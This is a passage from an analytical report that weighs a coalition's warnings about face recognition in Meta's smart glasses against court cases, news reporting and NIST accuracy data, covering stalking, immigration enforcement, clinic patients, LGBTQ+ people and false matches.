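Refuge describes a survivor it calls Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser used the watch's linked cloud accounts to find her emergency accommodation. After she got rid of the watch, a private investigator he had hired found her at her next refuge, and Refuge suspects that technology helped the investigator do so. Police told her that no crime had taken place because she had "not come to any harm". Her case supports both sides of the argument, because her abuser found her without face recognition but was willing to pay for another method when the first one stopped working.

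### Amy Boyer and the cases since

The best documented case of a stalker buying a victim's location is from 1999. The undisputed facts come from *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2002), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. On July 29, 1999, Liam Youens asked Docusearch, an internet investigation service, for the birth date of Amy Boyer, a New Hampshire woman. The company sent him the birth dates of several other women named Amy Boyer, but not hers. He then gave the company her home address to improve the search.

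Youens bought Boyer's Social Security number for $45 from Docusearch, which got it from a credit reporting agency. He also ordered her work address for $109. To get it, a subcontractor telephoned Boyer, lied about her own identity and persuaded Boyer to say where she worked. Docusearch gave Youens the address, a dental office, on September 8. The search had taken nearly six weeks and cost him about $200 after one refund. On October 15 he drove to the office, shot Boyer as she left work and killed himself.

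UNH Magazine's *Alumni Profiles* describes Youens as a high school classmate Boyer barely knew, so she was not hiding from a former partner. But the case is a clear example of a stalker who already knew a woman's name and home address, bought the information he still lacked, and used it to kill her.

Boyer's mother sued, and the federal judge asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court to resolve the open questions of state law, which it did in *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (2003). The justices held that sellers of personal information must take reasonable care because stalking is a foreseeable enough result of the sale. They mentioned two earlier California cases in which stalkers had used investigators to get home addresses. According to the family's court papers, which EPIC cited in a brief it filed in the case, Docusearch's owners had named "jealous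 ex-boyfriends" among the clients they wanted to avoid. EPIC's brief is an advocate's account of one side's evidence.

The justices also ruled that a work address isn't private if members of the public can readily observe it. That seems fair when a passer-by happens to see a woman enter her office, but it's harder to accept when a man has paid someone to find the office. Face recognition would raise the same difficulty, because anyone on the street can see her face. The decision concerned investigators and information brokers and did not settle whether a company that makes glasses would owe a similar duty.

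The public evidence is much thinner for face search engines. In 2022 the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the UK's data protection regulator that PimEyes facilitates stalking (Malwarebytes, *Face search engine PimEyes accused of "surveillance and stalking"*, 2022). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 109* records critics' warnings that people could use PimEyes to stalk women. Neither source establishes that a particular stalker used it to find a particular victim. Such cases may exist but go unrecorded, because a survivor whose abuser finds her cannot tell whether he searched for her face.

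There is no recorded case of an abuser using face recognition in glasses to find a survivor. But Meta has not released the feature, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about what would happen if it did.

### Children

In the text published by the ACLU of Massachusetts, the April signatories wrote that abusers could use NameTag to "identify, track, and harm children". They did not footnote this claim or say whether they meant strangers or violent parents, though each would need the glasses to do something different.

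A stranger who looked at a child through the glasses often wouldn't get a name. Meta doesn't allow children under 13 to have Instagram accounts, and it makes younger teenagers' accounts private by default. Some children lie about their age. Many parents also post pictures of their children publicly, but a mother's account wouldn't necessarily add her child's face to the gallery of faces the glasses search. The stranger might have more success identifying the parent standing next to the child.

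A violent parent already knows the child's name and wants to know where the child is. Finding the school would be enough, because the child goes there at the same time every weekday and the other parent, or someone she trusts, often comes at the end of the day. He could use the glasses to identify a teacher on a class outing and then look up where she works, but he could also read the school's name on a sweatshirt. A faceprint made from photos of a toddler may fail to match the same child at seven, because young children's faces change quickly. He would be more likely to recognize the mother at the school gate, which he could do without the glasses.

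## Immigration agents, immigrants and protesters

A masked agent in a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uniform wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses to an immigration raid outside a Home Depot in Los Angeles on June 30, 2025. The letter's footnote on immigration agents cites 404 Media's report about him, *A CBP Agent Wore Meta Smart Glasses to an Immigration Raid*. The glasses' recording light was off in the photos and short video that 404 Media obtained, and it could not establish whether he had filmed anything.

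At a later raid in Charlotte, North Carolina, a Border Patrol agent wore the glasses with the recording light on, according to 404 Media's *Border Patrol Agent Recorded Raid with Meta's Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*. Gioino's *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech* (2026) reports that people had seen agents wearing them in at least six states by May 2026. Border Patrol agents also used them to film protesters in Evanston, Illinois. The glasses did not recognize anyone in these cases, because Meta had not released a face recognition feature.

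The agents apparently wore their own glasses. Meta told 404 Media it had no contract with CBP, and CBP said it had no arrangement with Meta. CBP and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), forbid staff to record enforcement work with personal devices. On-duty staff may use only cameras the agency has issued and approved, according to Biometric Update's *CBP’s body worn camera rules collide with consumer AI glasses*. One reason for such a rule is that an agency can keep and disclose footage from its own cameras, while an agent controls what is on his own phone. Jay Stanley of the ACLU asked whether agents who filmed themselves abusing someone could hide the video.

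The agent in Charlotte seems to have broken the rule in front of people who were filming him. If agents ignore a ban on recording, they might also ignore a ban on using NameTag.

Meta's spokesperson asked 404 Media why it named the company when its stories about agents' face recognition app had referred only to "phones". The complaint was reasonable, since agents were using the phones to recognize people.

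### Mobile Fortify

Agents of CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already use a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify. Its existence became public in June 2025 through a leaked email in which ICE told its deportation staff to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. An agent points a phone at someone's face or photographs their fingerprints, and the app searches for a match.

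According to Gioino, the app searches the DHS system IDENT, which alone has more than 270 million biometric records, as well as the State Department's visa and passport photos, the FBI's national crime database and state driver's license records. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) explains that if the app finds a match, it shows the agent biographical details and whether the person is under an order of removal.

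Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026, partly over the Mobile Fortify app. They alleged that agents had used it more than 100,000 times since June 2025, which is about 400 to 500 scans a day. They also quoted DHS's admission that an agent might photograph a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. EPIC (2025), citing a DHS privacy document, reports that people cannot opt out and that ICE keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are citizens. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which signed the April letter, has sued for records of how agents use the app (*Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*).

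The best documented error comes from a CBP official's testimony. Agents scanned a detained woman's face during a raid, and the app returned two different names, both wrong (404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*). The cause isn't publicly known, but in a gallery of hundreds of millions of images, a slight change of angle can make a different stranger the top match.

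An error of this kind does less harm if the agent treats the result as a lead and checks it. Common Dreams quotes Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying ICE officials told him that they regard an apparent match as "definitive". Thompson said an officer could then disregard a birth certificate showing that the person is American. This would be a serious misuse of the technology, because a match means only that two faceprints are similar. beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, which excerpts a WIRED investigation, makes the same point about Mobile Fortify.

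DHS also wants local police to scan faces. CBP had earlier made a simpler app for police departments that help ICE. It displayed instructions either to release the person or to contact ICE, but as of February 2026 it was unclear whether any department used it (Just Futures Law, 2026). In June, Cox reported a plan to give an app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies, and two weeks later NPR ran a story headlined *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

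### Glasses for ICE

DHS is planning its own face recognition glasses. Its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes a prototype "that enables biometric identification of illegal aliens" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Smart glasses and the new DHS surveillance budget*). The glasses are one part of a research program on detention and removal, for which DHS requested $7.5 million in total. A DHS official said the glasses would "supplement" Mobile Fortify (404 Media's *ICE Plans to Develop Own Smart Glasses*).

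Klippenstein's *ICE Glasses* reported a target date of September 2027, which looks ambitious. Matthew Elliston, an assistant director of ICE, said the agency had been "toying with the idea of wearable facial matching" and was still looking for a vendor. He also said the White House was asking him for weekly updates, according to FedScoop's *White House pressing ICE for updates on wearable identity verification technology*. A DHS spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had committed no funds to smart glasses.

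Ten Democratic senators asked DHS in May to drop the plan. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they warned that one officer wearing the glasses could scan thousands of faces a day. If so, one officer would scan more faces than all the users of Mobile Fortify combined did in its first months. The figure is a guess at what the hardware would allow, but the reasoning is sound. An agent with a phone has to stop in front of someone and hold it up, so agents scan only people they have already picked out. Glasses that scanned continuously would scan everyone the agent walked past.

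Markey, Wyden, Merkley and Representative Pramila Jayapal had introduced a bill in February that would ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition and make them delete the biometric data they had collected. The bill had not left committee by May.

### What Meta's gallery would add

The signatories wrote that agents could use Meta's feature "to automate the targeting of Latino, Asian, and Black immigrant populations". Agents can already search government galleries with a phone, so the claim depends on what Meta's gallery would add.

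Face recognition in Meta's glasses would tell immigration agents very little new about most immigrants who already have government records. Someone who overstayed a visa has a photo in the State Department's files, and someone whom border agents caught and released probably has one in IDENT. Agents can use Mobile Fortify to identify both, and it may also show whether a judge has ordered them to leave. A match with an Instagram account would supply a name and perhaps some personal photos.

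If Meta built the version of NameTag that covers public Instagram accounts, the glasses could name some people whom Mobile Fortify cannot. These people crossed the border without meeting an agent and have never held a US visa or driver's license, but they have public accounts under their own names. The accounts would not show their immigration status, and searching government records for their names may turn up nothing. An agent might then guess their status from a hometown, a flag or posts in Spanish. The signatories' worry about ethnic targeting seems strongest here, because plenty of citizens have all of these on their accounts.

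An account can also help agents find someone they already want. Biometric Update's *ICE smart glasses plan adds to lawmaker concerns over Palantir* reports that a senior ICE official described agents as having a list of 20 million potential targets within reach on their iPhones. It is harder to know where those people are now, and a public account may reveal a workplace or a cousin's address. Agents could look at the account without the glasses, but they would first have to find it, which is difficult when it is under a nickname.

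Bosworth's narrower version, limited to people the wearer has met or has told the glasses to remember, would hardly help an immigration agent identify strangers at a raid. But the agent could use it to build his own small collection of faces, for example of people he had questioned before.

"Automate" is too strong a word for any version of NameTag that Meta is known to have considered. The feature would attach names to faces, but agents would still decide which neighborhoods to raid and whom to stop. During Operation Metro Surge in early 2026, DHS sent thousands of agents to Minnesota, and the city of Minneapolis estimates that they made 4,000 arrests. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that Mobile Fortify was integral to the campaign and that the burden of such technology falls unevenly by race. Their example is evidence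 for the danger the signatories describe, but it involves a government app rather than Meta's glasses. The planned ICE glasses would fit the signatories' description much better than Meta's.

### Faces in public and the Fourth Amendment

The signatories also say the feature is "primed to be coopted for police surveillance, circumventing the Fourth Amendment". They do not explain how, but it could happen in at least two ways.

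Investigators usually need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to get a company's private records about someone, depending on what they ask for. An agent could instead buy the glasses and use NameTag without asking Meta for anything. The software that WIRED found did its matching on the phone, so Meta might not know whom the agent had identified. Meta's terms of service could forbid police to use the feature, but the company would have trouble telling an agent from any other customer. Federal agencies have similarly bought phone location data from brokers without getting warrants.

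The other way is through private wearers. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not ordinary people acting on their own. If a man identifies everyone at a demonstration with his glasses and emails the list to ICE, the agency has generally not conducted a search. That changes if agents asked him to do it.

When Courthouse News asked about agents recording people, Representative Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, gave the usual reply: "There is no expectation of privacy when you're in the street" (*DHS startles Congress with request for millions to develop ICE 'smart glasses'*). Supreme Court precedent supports him. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The Court wrote in *Katz* that what a person knowingly exposes to the public is not protected, and in *United States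 v. Dionisio* (1973) that nobody can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world".

The reply works well for looking at a face but less well for identifying the person. A woman on a bus shows everyone her face, but not her name, visa history or address. Until recently, an officer who wanted her name usually had to ask, and she could often decline unless he had grounds to detain her. Face recognition would let him find out her name without asking.

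*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) gives the signatories some support. The Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records, even though most of the movements in them took place in public. The justices were concerned about how much a complete record reveals. One glance by one agent reveals far less, but if thousands of agents' glasses stored the time and place of every face they saw, the result would be much more like the records in *Carpenter*.

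*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) makes Meta's product legally relevant even if no agent wears it. Police had used a thermal camera to measure heat coming from a house, and the Court called this a search, partly because the device was not in general public use. The ruling was about the home, where protection is strongest, and may not extend to the street. But a government lawyer could argue that people cannot reasonably expect to be anonymous in public once millions own glasses that recognize faces.

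None of these decisions concerned face recognition, so the signatories' phrase is best read as a prediction about how agencies would behave. Cody Venzke of the ACLU argues that biometric checks used to happen in places people chose to enter, such as airports, and that DHS has now extended them to the whole country. He adds that people can't change their face as they can their address or even their Social Security number.

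### Protesters and observers

Agents have used cameras and databases against people who were watching them. In Portland, Maine, in January 2026, an ICE officer filmed a protester and told her that her information would go into a database of domestic terrorists. In Minneapolis, an agent photographed a woman who was documenting ICE activity in her neighborhood, then recited her personal details, including her address. She later said she had been terrified. The ten senators cite both incidents in their letter to DHS. They do not say how the agent in Minneapolis got the address. He may have used her face or a license plate to find it.

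The database in Maine may not exist in the form the officer described, and he may have mentioned it only to scare her. But *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from a lawsuit over ICE's treatment of observers in Maine, which show how information that ICE stores about a "subject" can feed into CBP's screening at the border. An observer could therefore face questions at an airport long after a protest.

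Most protesters are probably citizens, and Meta's gallery would add more to the government's for citizens than for anyone else. A passport photo or driver's license gives a name, an age and perhaps an address. An Instagram account may show who the protester's friends are, which groups she belongs to and what she thinks of the president. That information would be far more useful to agents looking for critics of the government than to agents looking for people to deport.

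Bosworth's version could be enough for this purpose, since agents often meet the same observers more than once. An agent could set his glasses to recognize a woman who films raids, and they would alert him if she appeared at the next one. He would not need a government database, and his agency might have no record of it.

Police sometimes have good reason to identify a person in a crowd, such as someone who has thrown a bottle at an officer. They can do so afterwards with a picture of that one person. The signatories' objection applies much more strongly to identifying everyone who attended, because people who expect to be identified may stay at home. The number who would stay away is hard to measure, and the signatories offer no estimate.

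Private wearers may be a larger worry than ICE agents, who can identify people with Mobile Fortify whatever Meta decides. Private wearers don't have that app, but with NameTag, a protester's angry neighbor could identify the people on a picket line and send their names to their employers.

### Agents, politicians and executives

The public could use the same glasses to identify agents. Many immigration agents wear masks on duty, and the senators found it ironic that agents would want privacy for themselves and face recognition for everyone else. Philadelphia passed a law requiring federal agents in the city to show their badges and faces. A federal judge paused it, ruling that it probably interfered unconstitutionally with federal operations, according to Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law*.

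Activists collect the names themselves. The ICE List, which describes itself as the largest public database about ICE, announced a phone app for use in the field in November 2026, initially as a closed test (Skinner 2026, *Bringing the Largest Public ICE Database to Your Phone*). The announcement does not describe it as a face recognition app.

One serious argument for identifying agents is that someone injured by an agent needs to know who did it before they can complain or sue the agent. This is very difficult when the agent is masked and refuses to give a name. But a name can also be entered into a people-search site, which may show where the agent's children live. A badge number would allow a complaint or lawsuit without allowing that search, while face recognition can't be limited in that way.

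NameTag would also be unreliable for identifying agents. A mask hides the nose and mouth, which lowers the similarity scores, and agents can make their accounts private. A glasses wearer who lowered the threshold to get more matches would accuse more innocent people.

The signatories warn of "activists across the political spectrum" and count politicians and executives among the people at risk, but they do not mention agents. Politicians and executives have been attacked. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a New York hotel where his company was holding an investor meeting. In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota legislator, and her husband at their home. Investigators said the suspect's notebooks listed people-search sites.

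Neither killer needed face recognition. Thompson's company had a scheduled event, and Hortman's name was public, so the hard part was locating the victims rather than identifying them. Face recognition would matter more in chance meetings. Few people would recognize the head of an oil company at the next restaurant table, but his portrait is probably on the company's website, and he may have a public social media account. Junior staff in a politician's office are even less known, and they have no bodyguards.

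The New York Police Department's counterterrorism unit reportedly warned in a 2026 memo that the glasses posed a surveillance risk, according to Yildirim. Immigration agents were wearing the glasses by then.

### What Meta has disclosed about the agencies

Meta does not appear to have publicly answered the coalition's demand that it disclose any talks with ICE, CBP or other agencies about its glasses and the data from them. The closest it has come to an answer was in August 2025, eight months before the letter, when it told 404 Media that it had no contract with CBP.

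That statement covers less than the coalition asked. It does not rule out talks with ICE or CBP, which can go on for a long time before a contract is signed. A company can also hand over a customer's footage in response to a legal order without any contract. The statement did not mention ICE, which has since started looking for a vendor for its own glasses. No public evidence links Meta to that project. However, Meta has agreed to develop augmented reality equipment for the US military with Anduril, a defense contractor, so it does not avoid government work on wearables on principle.

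## LGBTQ+ people, clinic patients and workers identified against their will

A protester who learns the name of a patient outside an abortion clinic can link her to the clinic's services, because he already knows what the building is for. Her name and the clinic's address are not secret, but she may have told nobody that she went there. Someone watching a gay bar, a mosque or a union meeting can make the same kind of link. An immigration agent who learns a stranger's name has more left to find out, because the agent still has to look up whether that person may stay in the country.

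The harm depends largely on who finds out. A stranger may not care that a man drinks at a gay bar, but his father, landlord or bishop might. A friends-only version of NameTag might not protect him from people he knows, just as it might not protect a survivor from her old acquaintances.

### Outside a clinic

The signatories give the example of opponents of abortion or IVF who "stake out clinics and identify everyone coming and going". These opponents would need somewhere to stand, a clear view of each face and a face database that included strangers. Finding a place to stand is often easy. In *Free Speech off my Body*, a law review article about filming outside Californian clinics, Tribble (2021) notes that those in Los Angeles and San Francisco seldom have a parking lot or other property between the street and the door.

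The glasses could name only people whose faces are in their gallery. Bosworth's version of NameTag would not name strangers, and one covering public accounts would name only some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people enter a clinic in a day: 10 staff, 20 companions and 30 patients, 10 of whom have come for an abortion. If the glasses named a third of them, about the Harvard students' success rate, the protester would have 20 names. Three or four would belong to abortion patients, and the rest to staff, companions and patients who came for other care, such as contraception. He could not tell from the names who had come for an abortion, and he might publish all 20.

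He could narrow the list by coming back, because staff arrive every working day and IVF patients typically visit several times in a couple of weeks for scans and blood tests. Some states also make abortion patients attend a counseling appointment first. Opponents of abortion have used license plates to keep such records. At a training session in Austin in 2014, Karen Garnett of the Catholic Pro-Life Committee of North Texas described a "very sophisticated spreadsheet" that showed "whether or not a client comes back", according to Whole Woman's Health's *Anti-Choice Groups Caught on Tape Admitting to Harassment, Stalking Tactics*. The Austin Chronicle's *Undercover Audio Reveals Anti-Abortion Tactics* (2014) adds that she taught activists to note each car's make and model and a description of the patient.

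That spreadsheet worked without names, so even Bosworth's version of face recognition could replace it. The glasses could alert a protester when a woman whose face he had saved came back. Unlike a list of license plates, they would also work on a patient who came by bus.

Monitoring license plates at abortion clinics has often involved outing and contacting patients, according to Talking Points Memo's *Tracking License Plates At Abortion Clinics?* Federal law has restricted access to drivers' records since the 1990s, but a plate still shows which state a car is registered in. An organizer of clinic escorts in North Carolina recalled a protester telling an arriving patient, "I see you drove in from Alabama, where abortion is illegal", according to the SPLC, a civil rights group. With the patient's name, the protester could have reported her to someone in Alabama.

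Protesters also film the patients. In Charlotte, people driving into one clinic's parking lot often had to pass protesters with cameras and clipboards, as Ohlheiser reported in *Anti-abortion activists are collecting the data they’ll need for prosecutions post-Roe* (2022). In Southern California, a man posted videos of his encounters with patients on YouTube until Planned Parenthood's state affiliates sent him a cease-and-desist letter in 2018. He stayed away after that, but the affiliates' former chief lawyer told Tribble that she did not consider such letters a long-term solution. Other activists livestream their protests, which Daly Barnett of EFF called "a vector for doxxing" (publishing someone's personal details) in KFF Health News' *Progressive and Anti-Abortion?*

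Old footage is a problem whatever Meta does, because a patient whom no viewer recognized in 2018 may now be identifiable to anyone who uploads a frame to a face search engine.

The law protects patients better against threats than against identification. A 1994 federal law prohibits force, threats and physical obstruction at clinics, and California prohibits posting patients' pictures online intending to threaten them or incite violence. A wearer who quietly read patients' names off his glasses and posted nothing would probably break neither law. Tribble argues that California should restrict filming patients without their consent, but the courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects filming from the street.

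Clinics might also have a use for face recognition, such as warning a receptionist when someone who has threatened the staff comes to the door. The gallery would need only a few known people, but the system would still have to scan every patient.

### Phone data about clinic visitors

The Veritas Society, an anti-abortion group, used phone location data to reach clinic visitors without posting anyone outside. Its advertising agency bought the data from a broker called Near Intelligence and used Near's website to draw lines around clinics. The group could then send ads to people whose phones had been inside the lines. The campaign targeted visitors to 600 Planned Parenthood locations in 48 states, according to *Wyden Reveals Phone Data Used to Target Abortion Misinformation* (2024), from Senator Ron Wyden's office. On its website, the group put the number of ads at more than 14 million, Beck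 writes for EFF. Near's chief privacy officer said the company had no technical controls to stop customers from targeting visitors to sensitive places, Healthcare Dive reports.

Some of the ads suggested that women could "save" their pregnancies. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group learned the women's names, and it did not need them to send ads. A protester with face recognition would get names, but he could watch only one door at a time, so he could not cover 600 clinics. A patient can avoid the ad targeting by leaving her phone at home. To avoid face recognition, she would have to cover her face. A surgical mask would hide part of it and would look ordinary at a clinic.

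The campaign is good evidence of motive, since a group was willing to pay to reach these women on a national scale.

### The priest and the dating app

Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill resigned as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops in July 2021, after The Pillar, a small Catholic news outlet, contacted the conference about his use of Grindr, a gay dating app. The Pillar had obtained commercial records of signals from the app, which included each signal's time, location and device number, but no names.

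The Pillar's *Pillar Investigates* (2021) explains how it tied one device to Burrill. The device was used regularly at the conference's headquarters and staff residence. It also appeared at meetings he attended, at his family's lake house, near his relatives' homes and at a hometown apartment where he was listed as a resident. Hardly anyone else would have been in all those places. The records also placed the device at gay bars and at a bathhouse in Las Vegas.

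Boorstein, Iati and Shin (2021) reported in *Top U.S. Catholic Church official resigns after cellphone data used* that some privacy experts could not recall a similar case. But a Denver nonprofit run by conservative Catholics also bought such data. It spent $4 million and obtained information from Grindr and similar apps, which it shared with bishops, according to Axios' *Denver-based Catholic nonprofit bought LGBTQ dating and hookup app data* (2023). The group said it was trying to find weaknesses in priests' training. Burrill sued Grindr in 2024, alleging that it had released his data (Melnick, *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says*).

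The Pillar had a year of one device's movements and had to work out whose device it was. A man wearing face recognition glasses outside a gay bar would get a person's name at once but would know about only one evening. To compile a record like Burrill's, he would have to follow his target from city to city or pool sightings with many other wearers. A person seen once could also say he was meeting a friend, but Burrill's near-daily use of Grindr ruled out that excuse.

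Even so, a priest or a teacher at a religious school could lose his job over one sighting. Someone who wanted to out him would need a few hundred dollars for glasses rather than $4 million, and would no longer need a wealthy donor or a data consultant.

### A protest in Delhi

Camera glasses have already exposed someone without face recognition. On March 29, 2026, a prankster wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses secretly filmed Shubnam, a transfeminine graphic designer, at a trans rights protest in Delhi. He posted an edited clip in late May. When people complained, Instagram at first said the clip broke none of its rules. The clip had more than five million views on Instagram and 9.8 million on YouTube before the platforms removed it, Rebelo reported in *First a prankster, now a policeman* (2026). Meta's spokesperson pointed to the recording light and said that users are responsible for obeying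 the law.

Viewers turned the clip into transphobic memes, some made with AI, and strangers now recognize Shubnam in the street when Shubnam is wearing a T-shirt and shorts. Shubnam was reluctant to file a complaint because it would mean visiting a police station, and past experiences with some officers had been bad.

Rebelo writes in *An Indian Trans Person’s Harrowing Encounter Fuels Backlash* (2026) that the organizers had posted volunteers to discourage filming because many participants were not out. Volunteers can stop someone who is holding up a phone, but they may not notice a camera in a pair of glasses. Strangers learned Shubnam's face because millions watched the clip. Someone who passed through the background for a second would usually stay anonymous, however many people watched. Face recognition could identify that person even if the video never went viral.

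Similar filming may be happening in the United States. The editor of a Seattle news site said she had seen right-wing news influencers wearing smart glasses at a trans rights rally, according to CJR's *Always On* (2026).

### The GLAAD figures

The signatories wrote that queer and trans people faced "a dramatic increase in hate crime incidents in 2024", with at least 84 injuries and 10 deaths, and that over half of the incidents targeted transgender and non-binary people. The numbers are correct, but they cover May 1, 2024, to May 1, 2025 (GLAAD, 2025), not the 2024 calendar year. GLAAD's *2.5 Anti-LGBTQ Incidents Every Day of 2024* (2025) gives different figures for the calendar year.

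| | May 2024 to May 2025 | Calendar year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 932 | at least 918 |
| Injuries | 84 | at least 90 |
| Deaths | 10 | 7 |
| Incidents targeting transgender and gender non-conforming people | 485 (52%) | at least 447 (48%) |

The "dramatic increase" is a bigger mistake. GLAAD reported that incidents overall had fallen by 20 percent from the year before, while those against transgender people had risen by 14 percent. The title of the GLAAD page the letter cites refers to a "dramatic rise" only in anti-trans incidents, but the signatories applied it to all LGBTQ+ people. They also called the incidents hate crimes, though GLAAD's count includes non-criminal acts such as protests at drag shows. GLAAD attributed one death and at least 26 injuries specifically to anti-trans hate, although a reader might assume that about half of the dead were transgender.

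GLAAD counted 1,042 incidents in 2025, about 5 percent more than in 2024, according to Metro Weekly's *Anti-LGBTQ Incidents Spiked Nationwide in 2025*. GLAAD gathers its reports from victims, the press, social media, partner groups and police, so the count depends partly on who reports incidents.

These figures are good evidence that some people would harm a stranger for being gay or transgender, which is why being identified can be dangerous. They do not measure harm from glasses or show how attackers found their victims. Of the 932 incidents, 208 targeted Pride flags and other symbols, so those attackers did not need to identify anyone.

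The signatories also cite a survey of 7,000 people in which 75 percent of LGBTQ respondents said harmful content had increased since January 2025, when Meta loosened its hate speech rules. *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) reports that three campaign groups, UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD, recruited the 7,032 respondents by inviting their own followers through email and social media. The groups didn't advertise the survey more widely because they feared trolls would distort it. People who follow such groups are more likely than most to have heard about the change in Meta's rules and to object to it. The signatories don't mention Sherman and colleagues' warning that the results are "not generalizable to all Meta users".

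Meta reported that the amount of rule-breaking content stayed largely the same in most problem areas in early 2025, as GLAAD acknowledges in its summary of the survey. That doesn't settle the matter either, because posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. The survey asked about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so it isn't direct evidence about the glasses.

### Teachers, clinic staff and union members

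Three teachers' unions (AFT Massachusetts, the Boston Teachers Union and LTU 1019 AFTMA) and the state's labor federation, the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, signed the letter. The text published by the ACLU of Massachusetts mentions "worker rights" in its first sentence but contains little about work. The most relevant passage is a warning about people employed in "fields that have been the subject of controversy". The text does not mention union meetings or picket lines.

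Teaching has become one of those fields. GLAAD counted 270 incidents aimed at students, school and university staff, and librarians in the year to May 2025, 10 percent more than the year before. Abortion clinics are an older example. The National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report* found that stalking of providers and clinic staff rose by 111 percent from 2024 to 2025 and death threats by 113 percent, and it partly blames the personal information available online. A nurse is easier to identify than a patient because she uses the same door every day, which gives protesters many chances to get a clear picture of her.

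C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents abortion providers, describes activists who enter clinics posing as patients, secretly record their visits and post the videos. Face recognition would help these activists, or their viewers, identify the staff by name.

At a union meeting, the main risk is that a manager could use the glasses to identify who attends. US labor law generally forbids private employers to spy on their workers' union activities, but workers would find it hard to prove that a manager in ordinary-looking glasses had done so. Face recognition would add little in a small shop, where the manager knows everyone by sight, but in a warehouse with two thousand workers, matching faces against public accounts could give him the names of some of the people who went in.

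### Sex workers

Decrim NY, Decriminalize Sex Work and the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade association, signed the letter. The letter does not discuss sex work, but these groups' concern is easy to understand, because many sex workers use a working name to keep clients from finding their homes and neighbors from learning what they do. A working name could not hide the faces of the massage parlor workers whom men filmed with Meta's glasses.

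Face recognition could link a woman's legal name and her work name in either direction. A client's glasses might show him the account she keeps under her legal name. A neighbor's might show the account she runs for work, which would be enough to expose her even if it gave only a stage name. Performers in adult films are especially easy to find because their faces are all over the web, often in films that other people own and the performers cannot take down.

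## False matches and the people they fall on

Most of the harms in the letter arise when face recognition identifies someone correctly. The signatories also fear misidentification, which they expect to harm people of color most. In the text published by the ACLU of Massachusetts, they write that face recognition is more likely to misidentify "Black and East Asian faces compared to white faces". They cite as evidence the 2019 report from NIST, the US government laboratory.

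### The 2019 tests

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. They counted false matches separately from misses, which are failures to connect two photos of the same person.

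False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration application photos, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and rates were also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged people.

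The signatories' sentence is therefore accurate for most of the algorithms, but it leaves out the exceptions. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, perhaps because the developers had trained them on more such faces. The team could not detect a difference in false matches between groups for a few search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. On many measures, NEC's algorithm was also the most accurate the team had tested.

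### NIST's current results

The 2019 figures are out of date, because developers have replaced those algorithms and NIST has kept testing. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says their errors are generally still uneven across demographic groups. In NIST's searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people, one algorithm produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

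The factor of 200 is partly due to the gallery, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so gave more chances for a false match. Adjusting for that reduces the factor to roughly 60. NIST warns that such figures do not apply to other galleries and advises buyers to know their own algorithm. Nobody outside Meta knows how NameTag's algorithm would perform on different groups.

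NIST also found that the software usually mistakes a person for someone of the same sex from the same part of the world, and that mistakes between groups are generally at least ten times rarer. The errors would therefore depend on who is in the wearer's gallery as well as on the passer-by. A wearer whose contacts are mostly Korean women would see the wrong name for a Korean woman more often than a wearer whose contacts are mostly Polish men.

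### How errors grow with the gallery

A tiny error rate can still produce many false matches, because the software compares each face with everyone in the gallery. If the gallery holds N people and the false match rate per comparison is f, the expected number of false matches for a passer-by who isn't in it is:

E = N × f

The table uses an illustrative rate of one in a million. The last column multiplies that rate by ten to represent a group the algorithm is less accurate for, and assumes that the people in the gallery belong to the same group as the passer-by.

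| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per face | At ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (one wearer's contacts) | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 (a small city) | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 billion (a very large social network) | 1,000 | 10,000 |

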